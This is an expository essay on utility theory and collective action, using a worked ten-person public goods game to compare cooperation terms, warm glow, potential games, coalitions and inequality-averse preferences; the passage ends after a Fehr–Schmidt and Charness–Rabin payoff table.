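# Cooperation and Social Structure as Terms in an Individual's Utility Function

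## What a utility function may be about

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each alternative a person might face, with higher numbers for the alternatives the person prefers. Textbook examples usually take the person's own income or consumption as the input. But most people also want things that no one person can own or consume, such as neighbours who help mend a sea wall, or a society in which people generally keep their agreements. Economists and philosophers disagree about how such wants fit into the theory, partly because of the word "utility" itself.

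Nora is choosing a town to live in. She wants a good income. She also wants to live among people who cooperate, partly because their cooperation makes her life easier and partly for its own sake. Income is a private good, since its benefit goes to one person. The share of residents who cooperate is a collective variable, meaning a feature of the group rather than of any one member. The formal theory gives no reason why her utility function can't include both, even though the cooperation is other people's.

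### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose Nora has three towns to choose from.

| Town | Her yearly income there | Residents who join in common work |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 60,000 | 20% |
| Eastfield | 50,000 | 70% |
| Westfield | 40,000 | 90% |

Nora prefers Eastfield to Westfield, and Westfield to Northfield. If she cared only about income, she would put Northfield first, and if she cared only about cooperation, Westfield. She cares about both, so she gives up some of each to get more of the other.

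Nora's ranking of the towns is a preference ordering. The theory defines strict preference and indifference from a single relation, "at least as good as". Nora strictly prefers Eastfield to Westfield if she finds Eastfield at least as good as Westfield but does not find Westfield at least as good as Eastfield. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function for a finite set of alternatives exists exactly when the ordering is complete (she can compare any two) and transitive (if she finds one alternative at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third). Nora's utilities could be 3 for Eastfield, 2 for Westfield and 1 for Northfield, or equally 100, 7 and −2. These numbers are ordinal, meaning that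 they represent only her order of preference, so it makes no sense to average them.

Choices under risk need more. Suppose Nora is indifferent between Westfield for certain and a lottery with a four-in-five chance of Eastfield and a one-in-five chance of Northfield. If we set Eastfield at 1 and Northfield at 0, Westfield must stand at 0.8, because the lottery is worth 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0. This is an expected utility, the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability and then summed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences among lotteries fit this pattern if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

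- Completeness: of Eastfield and Westfield, Nora prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: since she prefers Eastfield to Westfield and Westfield to Northfield, she prefers Eastfield to Northfield.
- Independence: since she prefers Eastfield to Westfield, she also prefers a coin toss between Eastfield and Northfield to a coin toss between Westfield and Northfield.
- Continuity: some lottery between Eastfield and Northfield is exactly as good to her as Westfield, a condition that fails for anyone who would accept no risk at all to one good for the sake of another.

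The resulting numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. The differences between them can now be compared in size. In terms of Nora's attitude to these gambles, the step from Northfield to Westfield is four times the step from Westfield to Eastfield.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. If Nora's preferences ran in a circle, so that she also preferred Northfield to Eastfield, she would swap a lease in Northfield for one in Westfield, swap that for one in Eastfield, and then pay a little to get Northfield back. She would have approved of every trade and ended up where she began, but with less money.

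Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a rational person must be able to rank two more people being made literate against two more people living to the age of sixty. Similarly, Nora may be unable to say how much income a more cooperative town is worth to her. An economist who identifies preference with choice would say she has a preference anyway, because she has to live somewhere and so must choose. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, and on their view her preferences may really be incomplete. Many of them would then require only that she could complete them without breaking the other axioms. This is a serious worry, but it arises whenever alternatives differ greatly in kind, as two careers might, even if no collective variable is involved.

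### Form and content

The four axioms restrict how Nora's preferences relate to one another, whatever those preferences concern. They do not refer to income or to her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

Selfish preferences are therefore not inherently more consistent than others. The best-known violations of independence concern only money. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery of 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a lottery in which 34 of 100 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 of 100 pay $2,500, and many take the second. The two problems differ only in what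 66 of the tickets pay, which is $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second. Within each problem, those tickets pay the same under either option, so under independence they should not affect the choice. A person who cares only about money can therefore fail to have an expected utility function, while Nora, who cares about other people's conduct, can have one.

Some philosophers hold that the feature that matters in a comparison may vary with the pair, so that speed decides between one pair of cars, safety between another, and beauty between a third. If Nora let income decide between some pairs of towns and cooperation between others, with no rule for weighing the two, her preferences might well be circular, and no utility function would represent them. The problem would come from the switching rather than from caring about cooperation, since a person who switched between salary and holidays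 would have it too.

Economists have long recognised this freedom of content. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' preferences, and he let each person rank whole social states. A social state is a full description of what everyone consumes, how much everyone works, and the amounts of collective activity such as municipal services. Each person may order these states "by whatever standards he deems relevant". Arrow's examples include a person who cares only about having a higher income than others and a believer in equality who ranks states by how equal incomes are. Both orderings satisfy the axioms and include a collective variable.

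Arrow also distinguished "tastes", a person's ordering by his or her own consumption, from "values", the ordering that results when the person adds general standards such as equity. This distinction helps explain why economists' utility functions so often look private. The market responds only to tastes, so a theory of what people buy can leave out the rest, and a reader who has met utility only in consumer theory may think the definition excludes it. Arrow thought the line between tastes and values was far from clear cut, since someone who enjoys the neighbour's well-kept lawn is in much the same state of mind as someone who enjoys his own. He admitted that an analyst who allows any ordering at all has less to reason from, but that does not make Nora's preferences incoherent.

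### Utility as advantage and utility as ranking

The formal theory easily admits collective variables, yet it seems odd to put one into a person's utility function. It is natural to ask, "How can their cooperation be my utility?", and the answer depends on a double meaning.

In plain English, "utility" means usefulness, as the philosopher John Broome points out in *Utility* (1991). Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to a thing's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness for the party concerned. Later economists used it for the benefit itself, so a person's utility came to mean that person's own good. They also gave it a second, technical meaning, the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In this sense a person "maximizes utility" merely because the function, by definition, assigns higher numbers to what she prefers. In *Lessons from economics*,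 Broome complains that economists slide from one meaning to the other, and that philosophers have picked up the habit.

The two senses differ even when a person's wants are entirely private. Suppose someone cares only about her own good but dislikes risk to it, and so prefers one unit of benefit for certain to an even chance of two units or none. If her expected utility function assigns zero to no benefit, it must assign two units less than twice the value of one. The function describes her choices correctly without measuring how much good she gets. Broome cites a similar remark by Arrow from 1951 that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new scale. Their scale is convenient for stating the laws of choice under risk, but that does not make it a measure of welfare.

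With the two senses apart, one can write out the argument behind the natural question.

1. Nora's utility function ranks alternatives by everything she wants.
2. Nora's utility is her own advantage.
3. Other people's cooperation, apart from what it brings her, is no part of her own advantage.
4. Therefore Nora cannot coherently want other people's cooperation apart from what it brings her.

Premise 1 is true if utility means a ranking, and premise 2 is true if it means advantage. If we use the ranking sense throughout, premise 2 becomes the claim that Nora ranks alternatives only by her own advantage, which is a false claim about her psychology as we have described her. If we use the advantage sense throughout, premise 1 is false. Both premises can be true together if, as some economists believe, a person's good consists in getting what he or she prefers, because Nora's overall ranking is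 then the same as her ranking by advantage. But premise 3 is then false, because anything Nora prefers, including a town full of cooperative strangers, counts towards her good. The conclusion does not follow on any of these readings.

A related mistake in the opposite direction is to conclude that, because cooperation appears in Nora's utility function, she must really want the satisfaction she gets from it. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls the underlying view "happiness theory" and argues against it. He observes that people want states of affairs in the outside world as well as states of their own minds, and that they want other people to actually be happy, even where an illusion of their happiness would feel the same. Parents who make sacrifices for their children may enjoy doing so, but the enjoyment is secondary. Often the pleasure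 depends on a prior desire. A supporter is pleased that the team won because he wanted it to win, and would otherwise struggle to find anything pleasant in the result. Harsanyi seems plainly right about this, and Nora's pleasure in a cooperative town may likewise depend on a prior desire for one.

The ranking sense, however, leaves out some distinctions. Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen went on to argue that people sometimes act from commitment, against their own welfare. If he is right, we cannot infer Nora's welfare from her overall ranking. A high number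 for Eastfield shows that she prefers it on the whole, but not how much of that preference concerns her own life. From here on, "utility" means the overall ranking, and "material payoff" means what a person receives in money or goods, before any concern for others or for the group.

### Ten people and a joint project

The difference matters most where material payoffs discourage cooperation. Suppose Nora and nine others each decide independently whether to contribute to a joint project. Each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 5 and raises the payoff of all ten players, including the contributor, by 1. If k people contribute, each contributor receives k − 5 and everyone else receives k.

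| Nora's choice | No others contribute | Five others contribute | All nine others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Do not contribute | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Nora receives 4 more by holding back (or "defecting"), whatever the others do, because she saves the 5 and loses only the 1 that her own contribution would have returned to her. In game theory, this means that defecting strictly dominates contributing. All ten players face the same figures, so if they all choose what earns them the most money, each gets 0, although each would have got 5 if all had contributed. Every contribution costs 5 and produces 10, so the group gains 5 and the contributor loses 4.

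This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the first such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* ranks the four payoffs in the two-player version, from best to worst, as defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection and cooperating alone. In the ten-person game the corresponding payoffs are 9, 5, 0 and −4.

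A strategy profile lists what every player does, and it is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only his or her own choice. A profile with any contributors is not an equilibrium here, because a contributor could gain 4 by switching alone. If nobody contributes, a player who switched alone would fall from 0 to −4. Universal defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though it benefits nobody.

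In some collective action problems, a benefit arrives only when enough people contribute, so a player does better by contributing if the group is exactly one contributor short. The ten-person game has no such threshold. It belongs with the versions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Thomas Schelling and Per Molander, in which each further contributor raises both everyone else's payoff and the total. Clean air and public health are plausible examples, since each contribution benefits everyone but gives the contributor back less than they put in.

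All the figures so far are material payoffs, measured in money, so the dominance argument shows only that Nora gets more money by defecting. She might still prefer getting 5 in a group where all ten contribute to getting 9 in a group where nine do, and that preference is consistent with the axioms. If the figures were utilities in the ranking sense, they would already include everything she cares about, so there would be no separate desire for cooperation to add.

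To write such a ranking down, one has to decide what the "cooperation" in it is, and there are at least four candidates.

- It may be the level of cooperation, written c, the share of members who contribute. In the ten-person game c is k/10, and Nora's own choice moves it by only a tenth.
- It may be the other players' utilities, if what she wants is that the other nine do well by their own lights. They may want the same for her, and then each person's utility depends on numbers that depend on it in turn.
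- It may be choices and beliefs. Nora may want the others to contribute willingly, or because they trust her to do so too, and in that case the outcome she ranks contains the very acts and expectations that were supposed to lead to it.
- It may be the group or its structure: who belongs, who depends on whom, how the members share what they produce. Two towns can have the same c and differ in all of these, and it is not obvious what number, if any, should stand for the difference.

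## Adding the level of cooperation to private payoffs

The level of cooperation is the easiest candidate to write down, since it is already a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that Nora's utility is simply

utility = material payoff + βc

where β (the Greek letter beta) is a weight that measures how much the level matters to her. If β is 30, she would give up 30 units of money to have the whole group cooperate rather than nobody, quite apart from anything their cooperation earns her, and 3 units for each further tenth of the group. The function assigns one number to every outcome of the ten-person game, so the ranking behind it is complete and transitive. It does assume a rate of exchange between money and cooperation. Someone who would accept no sum of money in return for a lower c needs a lexicographic ordering instead.

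### Solving the ten-person game

When Nora contributes, she pays 5, gets 1 back and raises c by 0.1. Her utility therefore changes by 1 − 5 + β/10, which is positive only if β is greater than 40. If β is 30, her utilities are as follows.

| Nora's choice | No others contribute | Five others contribute | All nine others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −1 | 19 | 35 |
| Do not contribute | 0 | 20 | 36 |

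The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back gives a player 1 more than contributing in every column, so if all ten players have this function, nobody contributes and each gets 0, although each values full cooperation at 35.

The reason is that Nora's contribution lowers her private payoff by 4 on balance and supplies only a tenth of the cooperation she wants, and she values that tenth at 3. The other nine tenths depend on other people, and she enjoys whatever they supply whether or not she contributes. So c is itself a public good, because every member who cares about it benefits from every contribution, even if they made none. None of the players had sufficient reason to supply the first public good, the joint project, and the new term adds a second.

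*Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) splits the effect of one more contribution into a private gain, which goes to the contributor, and an external gain, which goes to everyone else. Counting only money, one more contribution in the ten-person game brings a private gain of −4 and an external gain of 9. With β at 30, the private gain rises to −1 and the external gain to 36, so most of the added value goes to people other than the contributor.

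Players can have different weights. If Nora's β were 50 and everyone else's were 30, she would contribute no matter what the others did, because contributing would always raise her utility by 1. The other nine would still not contribute, because in this game each player's choice depends only on their own weight.

### Larger groups

In a group of n people, one contribution raises c by only 1/n. If each contribution still costs 5 and pays 1 to every member, Nora contributes only if β is greater than 4n, which is 400 in a group of a hundred. One might object that a contribution seldom produces more just because the group is larger. If it always produces 10 in total, split equally, the threshold becomes 5n − 10, or 490 in a group of a hundred. On either assumption, the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

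Nora's choice between towns shows how much more she can value living among people who cooperate than adding to their number herself. Suppose her utility is her yearly income plus β times the share of residents who join in common work. Since she found the four-in-five lottery as good as Westfield, β must be 40,000, which gives utilities of 78,000 for Eastfield, 76,000 for Westfield and 68,000 for Northfield. She gladly gives up 10,000 a year to live in Eastfield rather than Northfield, because the move raises the share of cooperators around her by fifty percentage points, which is worth 20,000 a year to her. But if Eastfield has 10,000 residents, her own decision to join in raises the share by one ten-thousandth, which is worth 4 a year to her, beyond whatever the work itself brings her.

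Economists found a similar result when studying charity. A standard model assumes that donors care about their own consumption and the total a charity receives. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that in this model the fraction of people who give falls towards zero as the economy grows. He counted this against the model because it conflicts with even the broadest facts about charity, and concluded that a realistic model must include motives other than altruism. The result is evidence about what motivates donors, but it doesn't show that a person who cared only about the total would be confused.

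### Changing the shape of the term

Nora need not value each tenth of the group equally. She might care a lot about having at least one cooperator, and less about each one after that. Or she might value only unanimity, and think a group with one free-rider is hardly better than a group with five. In general, she contributes if the increase in c that she causes is worth more than 4 to her, which can depend on how many others contribute.

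The table compares five functions. Each adds 30 to the payoff of 5 when everybody contributes, for a total of 35, and adds nothing to the payoff of 0 when nobody does.

| Term added to the material payoff | When Nora contributes | Who contributes in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 30c | Never | Nobody |
| 30√c | Only if nobody else does | Exactly one person |
| 30c² | If at least seven others do | Nobody, or everybody |
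| 30 if c = 1, otherwise 0 | If all nine others do | Nobody, or everybody |
| 30 for contributing oneself | Always | Everybody |

With the square root, the first contributor adds 9.5 to the value of the term and the second adds only 3.9, which is just too little to make contributing worthwhile. One person therefore contributes and gets about 5.5, while the nine others get 10.5 each, so everyone would prefer that someone else contribute. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers who each hope the other will shovel the snow. With the square, each new contributor adds more than the one before, and when at least seven others contribute, Nora's own contribution adds more than 4.

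The all-or-nothing bonus is the extreme case. If the nine others contribute, Nora gets 5 plus the bonus by contributing and 9 by holding back, so full cooperation is an equilibrium if the bonus is at least 4. This minimum is a tenth of what the linear term required, and it doesn't rise with the size of the group. But it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, however large the bonus, because a person who contributes alone loses 4 and doesn't get the bonus.

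This makes the game an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Peña and Nöldeke distinguish these games by greed, the temptation to defect when others cooperate, and fear, the reluctance to cooperate when others may defect. A prisoner's dilemma has both, a snowdrift game has only greed, and a stag hunt has only fear. Peña and Nöldeke prove that in prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games with any number of players, an inefficient equilibrium always has too little cooperation.

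Fear that others won't contribute can be enough to stop people from contributing. With a bonus of 30, Nora should contribute if she thinks the chance that all nine others will do so is above 4 in 30, or about 13%. If she treats their choices as independent, she must think each person is about 80% likely to contribute. In a group of a hundred, the figure is 98%. An all-or-nothing bonus therefore gives Nora a reason to cooperate only if she is also quite confident that each of the others will.

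The comparison shows that two people can place the same value on universal cooperation, and the same value on its absence, yet have quite different reasons to act. These terms may not explain anything, though, since an economist could pick whichever one fits the behaviour he has just observed.

### Warm glow

The last row of the table has a different kind of term, which depends on Nora's own act. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, gave this idea its usual name, "warm glow". He observed that people may give to charity out of social pressure, guilt or sympathy, or simply because they want that glow. His "impure altruist" gets utility both from the total given to the charity and from the act of giving.

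The addition changes what the theory predicts. Suppose the government taxes a donor one dollar and gives it to her charity. If she was already giving more than a dollar and cares only about the total her charity receives, she cuts her gift by a dollar, leaving the total unchanged. The standard model predicts this, but Andreoni considered the prediction too extreme to believe. If she also cares about giving itself, the tax is not a perfect substitute for her gift, so she cuts her gift by less than a dollar.

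In the ten-person game, let w be the value to Nora of having contributed. Contributing then changes her utility by w − 4, so if w is above 4, it is her best choice whatever the others do. The group's size has no effect on this, because her own act produces all of w rather than a tenth of it. If w is above 4 for all ten players, everyone contributes.

Warm glow describes a different desire from the desire for cooperation. Suppose that Nora's contribution would discourage two others from contributing. She would pay 5, the group would have one fewer contributor overall, and her material payoff would fall by a total of 6. With a warm glow of 7, she would still contribute, even though this would make the group less cooperative. With the βc function, she would not contribute at any positive β, because c would fall.

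Evren and Minardi (2011) define warm glow as the value that serving others has for the person who does it, apart from its social implications, and they derive it from preferences over sets of options. Someone who feels it wants the selfish option to be available even when she plans not to take it. If Nora feels warm glow, she would rather give her money voluntarily than have the town deduct it. If, by contrast, she cared only about money and c, she would be just as happy with a deduction that secured the same contributions. An observer could in principle tell these motives apart by letting her choose between voluntary giving and the deduction.

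### The general form

The βc function belongs to a family that mathematicians and economists have studied in its own right. Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2022), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, consider all games in which player i's payoff has the form

αᵢH(h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ)) − gᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the amount player i contributes, from zero to some maximum, and each function h converts a contribution into an addition to the common total. H turns that total into a benefit for everybody, αᵢ is the weight player i gives to the benefit, and gᵢ is the player's own cost. Pollution control and the provision of public goods fit this pattern.

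The ten-person game also has this form. In units of 5, a contribution costs 1 and the common benefit is the number of contributors, with a weight of (1 + β/10)/5. The weight is 0.2 when players have no concern for c (β = 0), 0.8 at β = 30, and 1 at β = 40. Adding βc therefore keeps the game's form and only raises the weight. An all-or-nothing bonus would instead change H, and a warm glow would reduce the private cost g.

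Gilles and colleagues give an example with the same linear benefits and costs. Every weight is below 1, but their sum, A, is above 1. In the only equilibrium nobody contributes anything, although the total payoff is greatest when everybody contributes the maximum. For the ten players at β = 30, A is 8. A player has reason to contribute alone if his or her own weight exceeds 1, and contributions benefit the group as a whole if A exceeds 1. People value cooperation but do not cooperate over the wide range of weights that meet the second condition but not the first.

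The main tool for finding equilibria in these games is a potential function. This is a single function of everyone's choices that goes up whenever any one player makes a change that benefits that player, and down whenever the change harms him or her. For social purpose games it is

P = H(h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ)) − g₁(x₁)/α₁ − … − gₙ(xₙ)/αₙ

To check this, suppose only player i changes strategy. Everyone else's cost terms stay the same and cancel. This leaves the change in H minus the change in gᵢ/αᵢ, and multiplying that difference by αᵢ gives exactly the change in player i's payoff.

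A strategy profile that maximizes P must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, since a player who could gain by switching would raise P further. If all the functions are continuous, P has a maximum, so at least one equilibrium exists. If, in addition, H is increasing and concave (each addition to the total brings no more benefit than the last) and costs rise ever more steeply, the only equilibrium is the profile that maximizes P. If H is a straight line, the equilibria are exactly the profiles that maximize P. For the ten players at β = 30, P = k − k/0.8 = −k/4, where k is the number of contributors, so P is highest when no one contributes.

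Other equilibria may exist when H has jumps. With an all-or-nothing bonus of 30, P in ordinary units is 0 when nobody contributes, −36 when nine people do and −10 when all ten do. Full cooperation is an equilibrium because −10 is higher than −36, so no single player gains by ceasing to contribute. But P is still higher when nobody contributes, and full cooperation would maximize P only if the bonus exceeded 40.

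The potential P differs from the group's total payoff. P divides each player's cost by that player's own weight, while the total payoff, once divided by A, has the same form but divides every cost by A, which is larger. Costs therefore count for more, relative to the common benefit, when a player acts alone than they do for the group. Gilles and colleagues use this to prove that, where H is increasing and concave and costs rise at least proportionally, total contributions in equilibrium never exceed the total that would be best for the group. An individual player may still contribute more than their share. In one of their two-player examples, the keener player contributes the maximum and the other nothing, while the best arrangement for the group has both contribute equally and produces more.

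### Coalitions of cooperators

If individuals acting alone contribute too little, perhaps some could agree to act together. Gilles and colleagues suppose that one coalition moves first, choosing its members' contributions to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Everyone outside it then responds individually. The coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

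The leading example is a common resource that eight people share. Each person's payoff is the amount they extract multiplied by the amount left when everyone has finished. In equilibrium they extract 8/9 of the resource, although 1/2 would be best for them as a group. If five people form a coalition, its members take 1/10 each and receive 1/80, while the three outsiders take 1/8 each and receive 1/64. This coalition is stable because a member who left would get only 1/100 and an outsider who joined would get only 1/72.

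The improvement in this example is small, though the paper describes it as significant. Total extraction falls from 8/9 to 7/8, and the total payoff rises by about 7% of the distance between the equilibrium and the best outcome. Coalition members gain almost nothing, since each would have received 1/81 without a coalition, and most of the benefit goes to the people who stayed out.

In another example, each player's cost is the square of their contribution. If all players have equal weights, the stability conditions allow only coalitions of two or three, however many players there are. With ten players of weight 1, a coalition of three raises total contributions from 5 to 8, while the best total would be 50.

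The ten-person game doesn't have costs that rise ever more steeply, as these stability theorems require, but one can apply the same test to it directly. At β = 30, each contribution is worth 4 to every player. Two people who decide together gain 8 from each contribution at a cost of 5, so they both contribute and get 3 each. If either left, the other would stop contributing and both would get 0. An outsider already gets 8 and would get only 7 by joining, so exactly two people cooperate.

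If β falls to 5, each contribution is worth only 1.5 to every player. Three people deciding together would gain a total of 4.5 from a contribution that costs 5, so it takes four to make contributing worthwhile, and a coalition of four is stable. The stable coalition is therefore larger when people care less about cooperation, because when they care more, fewer of them are needed to make contributing worthwhile and everyone else can leave the contributing to them.

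### Moral public goods

The same structure appears where people share a moral aim rather than a joint project. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies it to things that many people want for moral reasons, without expecting to benefit personally, such as less poverty in distant countries. Forethought is interested in a far future of enormous wealth, after what it calls an intelligence explosion.

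In its simplest model, each person's utility is x + mg, where x is spending on something that only that person values and g is everybody's total spending on a good that all of them value. Because m is below 1, each person acting alone spends everything on the private good. If there are N people and mN is above 1, all of them would be better off if everyone switched to the shared good. These are the same two conditions as before, with m as the individual weight and mN as the sum. In Forethought's example, a million people each value the private good a thousand times as much as the shared one. If they all switch, each gives up one unit of the private good and gets a million units of the shared one, a thousandfold gain by that person's own standards. Each would gain slightly more by being the only one not to switch.

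In Forethought's model, people value a total, so the gain from acting together grows with their number. Under the βc function, Nora values a share, so full cooperation adds β to her utility whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. This difference affects how much a large group can gain by coordinating, but the temptation to free-ride remains in both models.

Forethought sets out several assumptions behind the argument. People must value both goods linearly, so that each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. They must also be able to coordinate, and their values must overlap only partly, because people with no common aims have nothing to fund together and people with identical aims don't need to bargain. If people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods whatever the price, as many donors seem to do now, coordination doesn't change how much they spend.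 If their private wants become less pressing as they are met, one rich decision-maker may fund more of the shared good than many people acting separately, because the rich person runs out of urgent private uses for the money.

Coordination is the hardest condition to meet. One way to achieve it is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If Nora and her nine neighbours had a contract that took effect only when all ten signed, nobody would risk contributing in vain, which loses a person 4 under the all-or-nothing bonus. But a single refusal, even an irrational one, defeats the contract. If it needs only nine of the ten signatures, each person can hope to be the one who stays out.

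Forethought models a thousand people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. Each may sign a contract to pay a dollar if at least 900 people sign. With 900 signatures, each signatory would get $9 worth of benefit for $1. But if everyone signs with the same probability, set so that each person is indifferent between signing and not signing, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. The game also has equilibria in which exactly 900 people sign and the contract always succeeds, but everyone is in the same position, so nothing determines which 100 may stay out. Forethought concludes that taxation by governments is, for now, the most promising way to fund such goods.

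Nora can consistently value full cooperation at 35 and still not contribute. Her utility function ranks all ten players contributing above nobody contributing, but it ranks only the other nine contributing slightly above both. She has no reason to contribute on her own, because her contribution adds only a tenth of what she values, and that tenth is worth less to her than the contribution costs. Her concern for cooperation does affect which town she moves to and which rules she votes for. She would pay up to 35 for a rule that bound all ten players, including her, but only 5 if she cared only about money.

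## Whether the added term explains anything

If Nora contributes to the joint project although she would have 4 more by holding back, an economist can say that she has a taste for cooperation. Some critics object that the numbers in a game already include all the players' tastes, so adding this one counts it twice. Others object that an economist who may add a taste for whatever people happen to do can never be wrong, and so explains nothing.

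### Counting a taste twice

Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial and wonders why some scholars feel such a deep need to deny the obvious. His view rests on a distinction between modelling a game and analysing it, which Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, traces through Binmore's earlier books. Modelling a game means writing down what the players can do, what they know and how they rank the outcomes, and analysing it means working out from this what they will do. Binmore wants every motive, including the sympathy and commitment that Sen described, to be in the payoffs before the analysis starts. Anyone who then argues that the players might cooperate because they care about one another is describing a different game.

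The mistake is easy to make and can reverse a prediction. When Nora's β is 30, contributing always lowers her utility by 1, so she doesn't contribute. Suppose someone treats those utilities as the game's basic payoffs and adds another 30c because Nora likes cooperation. This raises her β to 60, even though her tastes haven't changed. Contributing now raises her utility by 2, and if the other nine players' utilities are changed in the same way, everyone contributes.

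The βc model avoids this because it starts from material payoffs. An experimenter can decide how much money people receive, but not how much they will care about each other or the group, so the monetary payoffs can form a prisoner's dilemma while the utilities form another game. Lehtinen also accepts that if somebody cooperates in a supposed prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs left out some of that person's motives or constraints. Social motives don't always remove the dilemma, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. This happens to the ten players when β is 30.

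Binmore also makes the stronger claim that choices define payoffs. On this view, we give defection the higher utility because we already know that the player would defect if she knew the other's choice, so it is nonsense to say that she defects because its utility is higher. Lehtinen replies that people playing a game reach only one outcome, so their choices can't show how they rank the others. He adds that a player who knows what the other has chosen is in a different situation from one who doesn't. If we may ask what Nora would do if she knew the other's choice, we may also ask whether she would pick joint cooperation over joint defection, and she would. Lehtinen still thinks that players in a true prisoner's dilemma should defect, but because defection is dominant rather than by definition. He seems right about this, because if Nora's choice in a game defined her payoffs in that game,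 nothing she did there could count as evidence against them.

### Fitting any behaviour at all

In *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (1997), Andrew Postlewaite argues that assuming self-interest doesn't restrict behaviour unless the economist also restricts what people's interests may be, since otherwise the economist can choose interests that make any act the most satisfying one. In *Social Norms and Preferences* (2010), he gives the example of positing a norm to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma after seeing people cooperate, which he calls "not very productive". He finds it plausible that evolution gave us a direct concern for rank, but he objects that models that include social concerns often rule out too little.

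Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, makes a similar complaint about economists who fit utility functions to laboratory behaviour. To answer it, he says, the fitted function must predict what people do in at least some new situations. In *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, he presents this as the orthodox method, in which economists infer a person's utility function from some choices and use it to predict others. He adds that the method has no "selfishness axiom", so a social term is allowed if it passes the same test.

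Suppose, for example, that Nora contributes in the ten-person game when it costs 5 but not when it costs 6. If her utility is money plus βc, her β is between 40 and 50. If she gets a warm glow from contributing, its value is between 4 and 5. Both terms fit what she did. In a group of twenty, where contributing costs 5 and still pays 1 to each member, her contribution raises c by only a twentieth, which is worth at most 2.5 to her. The βc model therefore predicts that she won't contribute, while the warm-glow model predicts that she will. At least one of the models is wrong, and an economist who kept the βc model by choosing a new β for the larger group would be doing what Postlewaite objects to.

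Another kind of test removes the other people. *Social preferences and expected utility* (2023) compares a two-person game with a one-person decision problem, designed so that any difference between a player's preferences in the two must come from her social preferences. In the ten-person game, a computer that keeps no money could replace Nora's nine companions. If she still paid 5 to get 1 back, a taste for human cooperation could hardly be the reason. The paper also proves that only some forms of social utility are possible if a player's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility in both settings. So even the general theory gives an economist less freedom than the objection suggests.

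### Two functions of other people's payoffs

The most widely used social preferences are functions of money alone. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed one in 1999 for people who dislike inequality. For player i in a group of n, it is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [a/(n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [b/(n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where x is a player's material payoff and each sum runs over the other players. The parameter a measures how much player i dislikes having less than others, and b how much he or she dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0 but below 1, and that a is at least as large as b, since most people mind being behind more than being ahead.

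Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published a more flexible function in 2002. With two players, it is

U = (1 − w)x + wy

where x is one's own payoff, y is the other player's, and w is the weight on the other player. The weight is ρ (rho) when one is ahead and σ (sigma) when one is behind, and a third parameter, θ (theta), reduces it if the other player has behaved badly. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) notes that the function can represent competitive people, people who dislike inequality and people who want a large total, depending on how its two main parameters compare. Without θ, setting ρ = b and σ = −a gives the two-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's function.

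In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. The table shows Nora's utilities if a and b are both 0.5 in the first function, and if ρ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2 in the second.

| Outcome | Nora's money | Other's money | Fehr–Schmidt utility | Charness–Rabin utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
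| Only Nora defects | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only Nora cooperates | 1 | 7 | −2 | 2.2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

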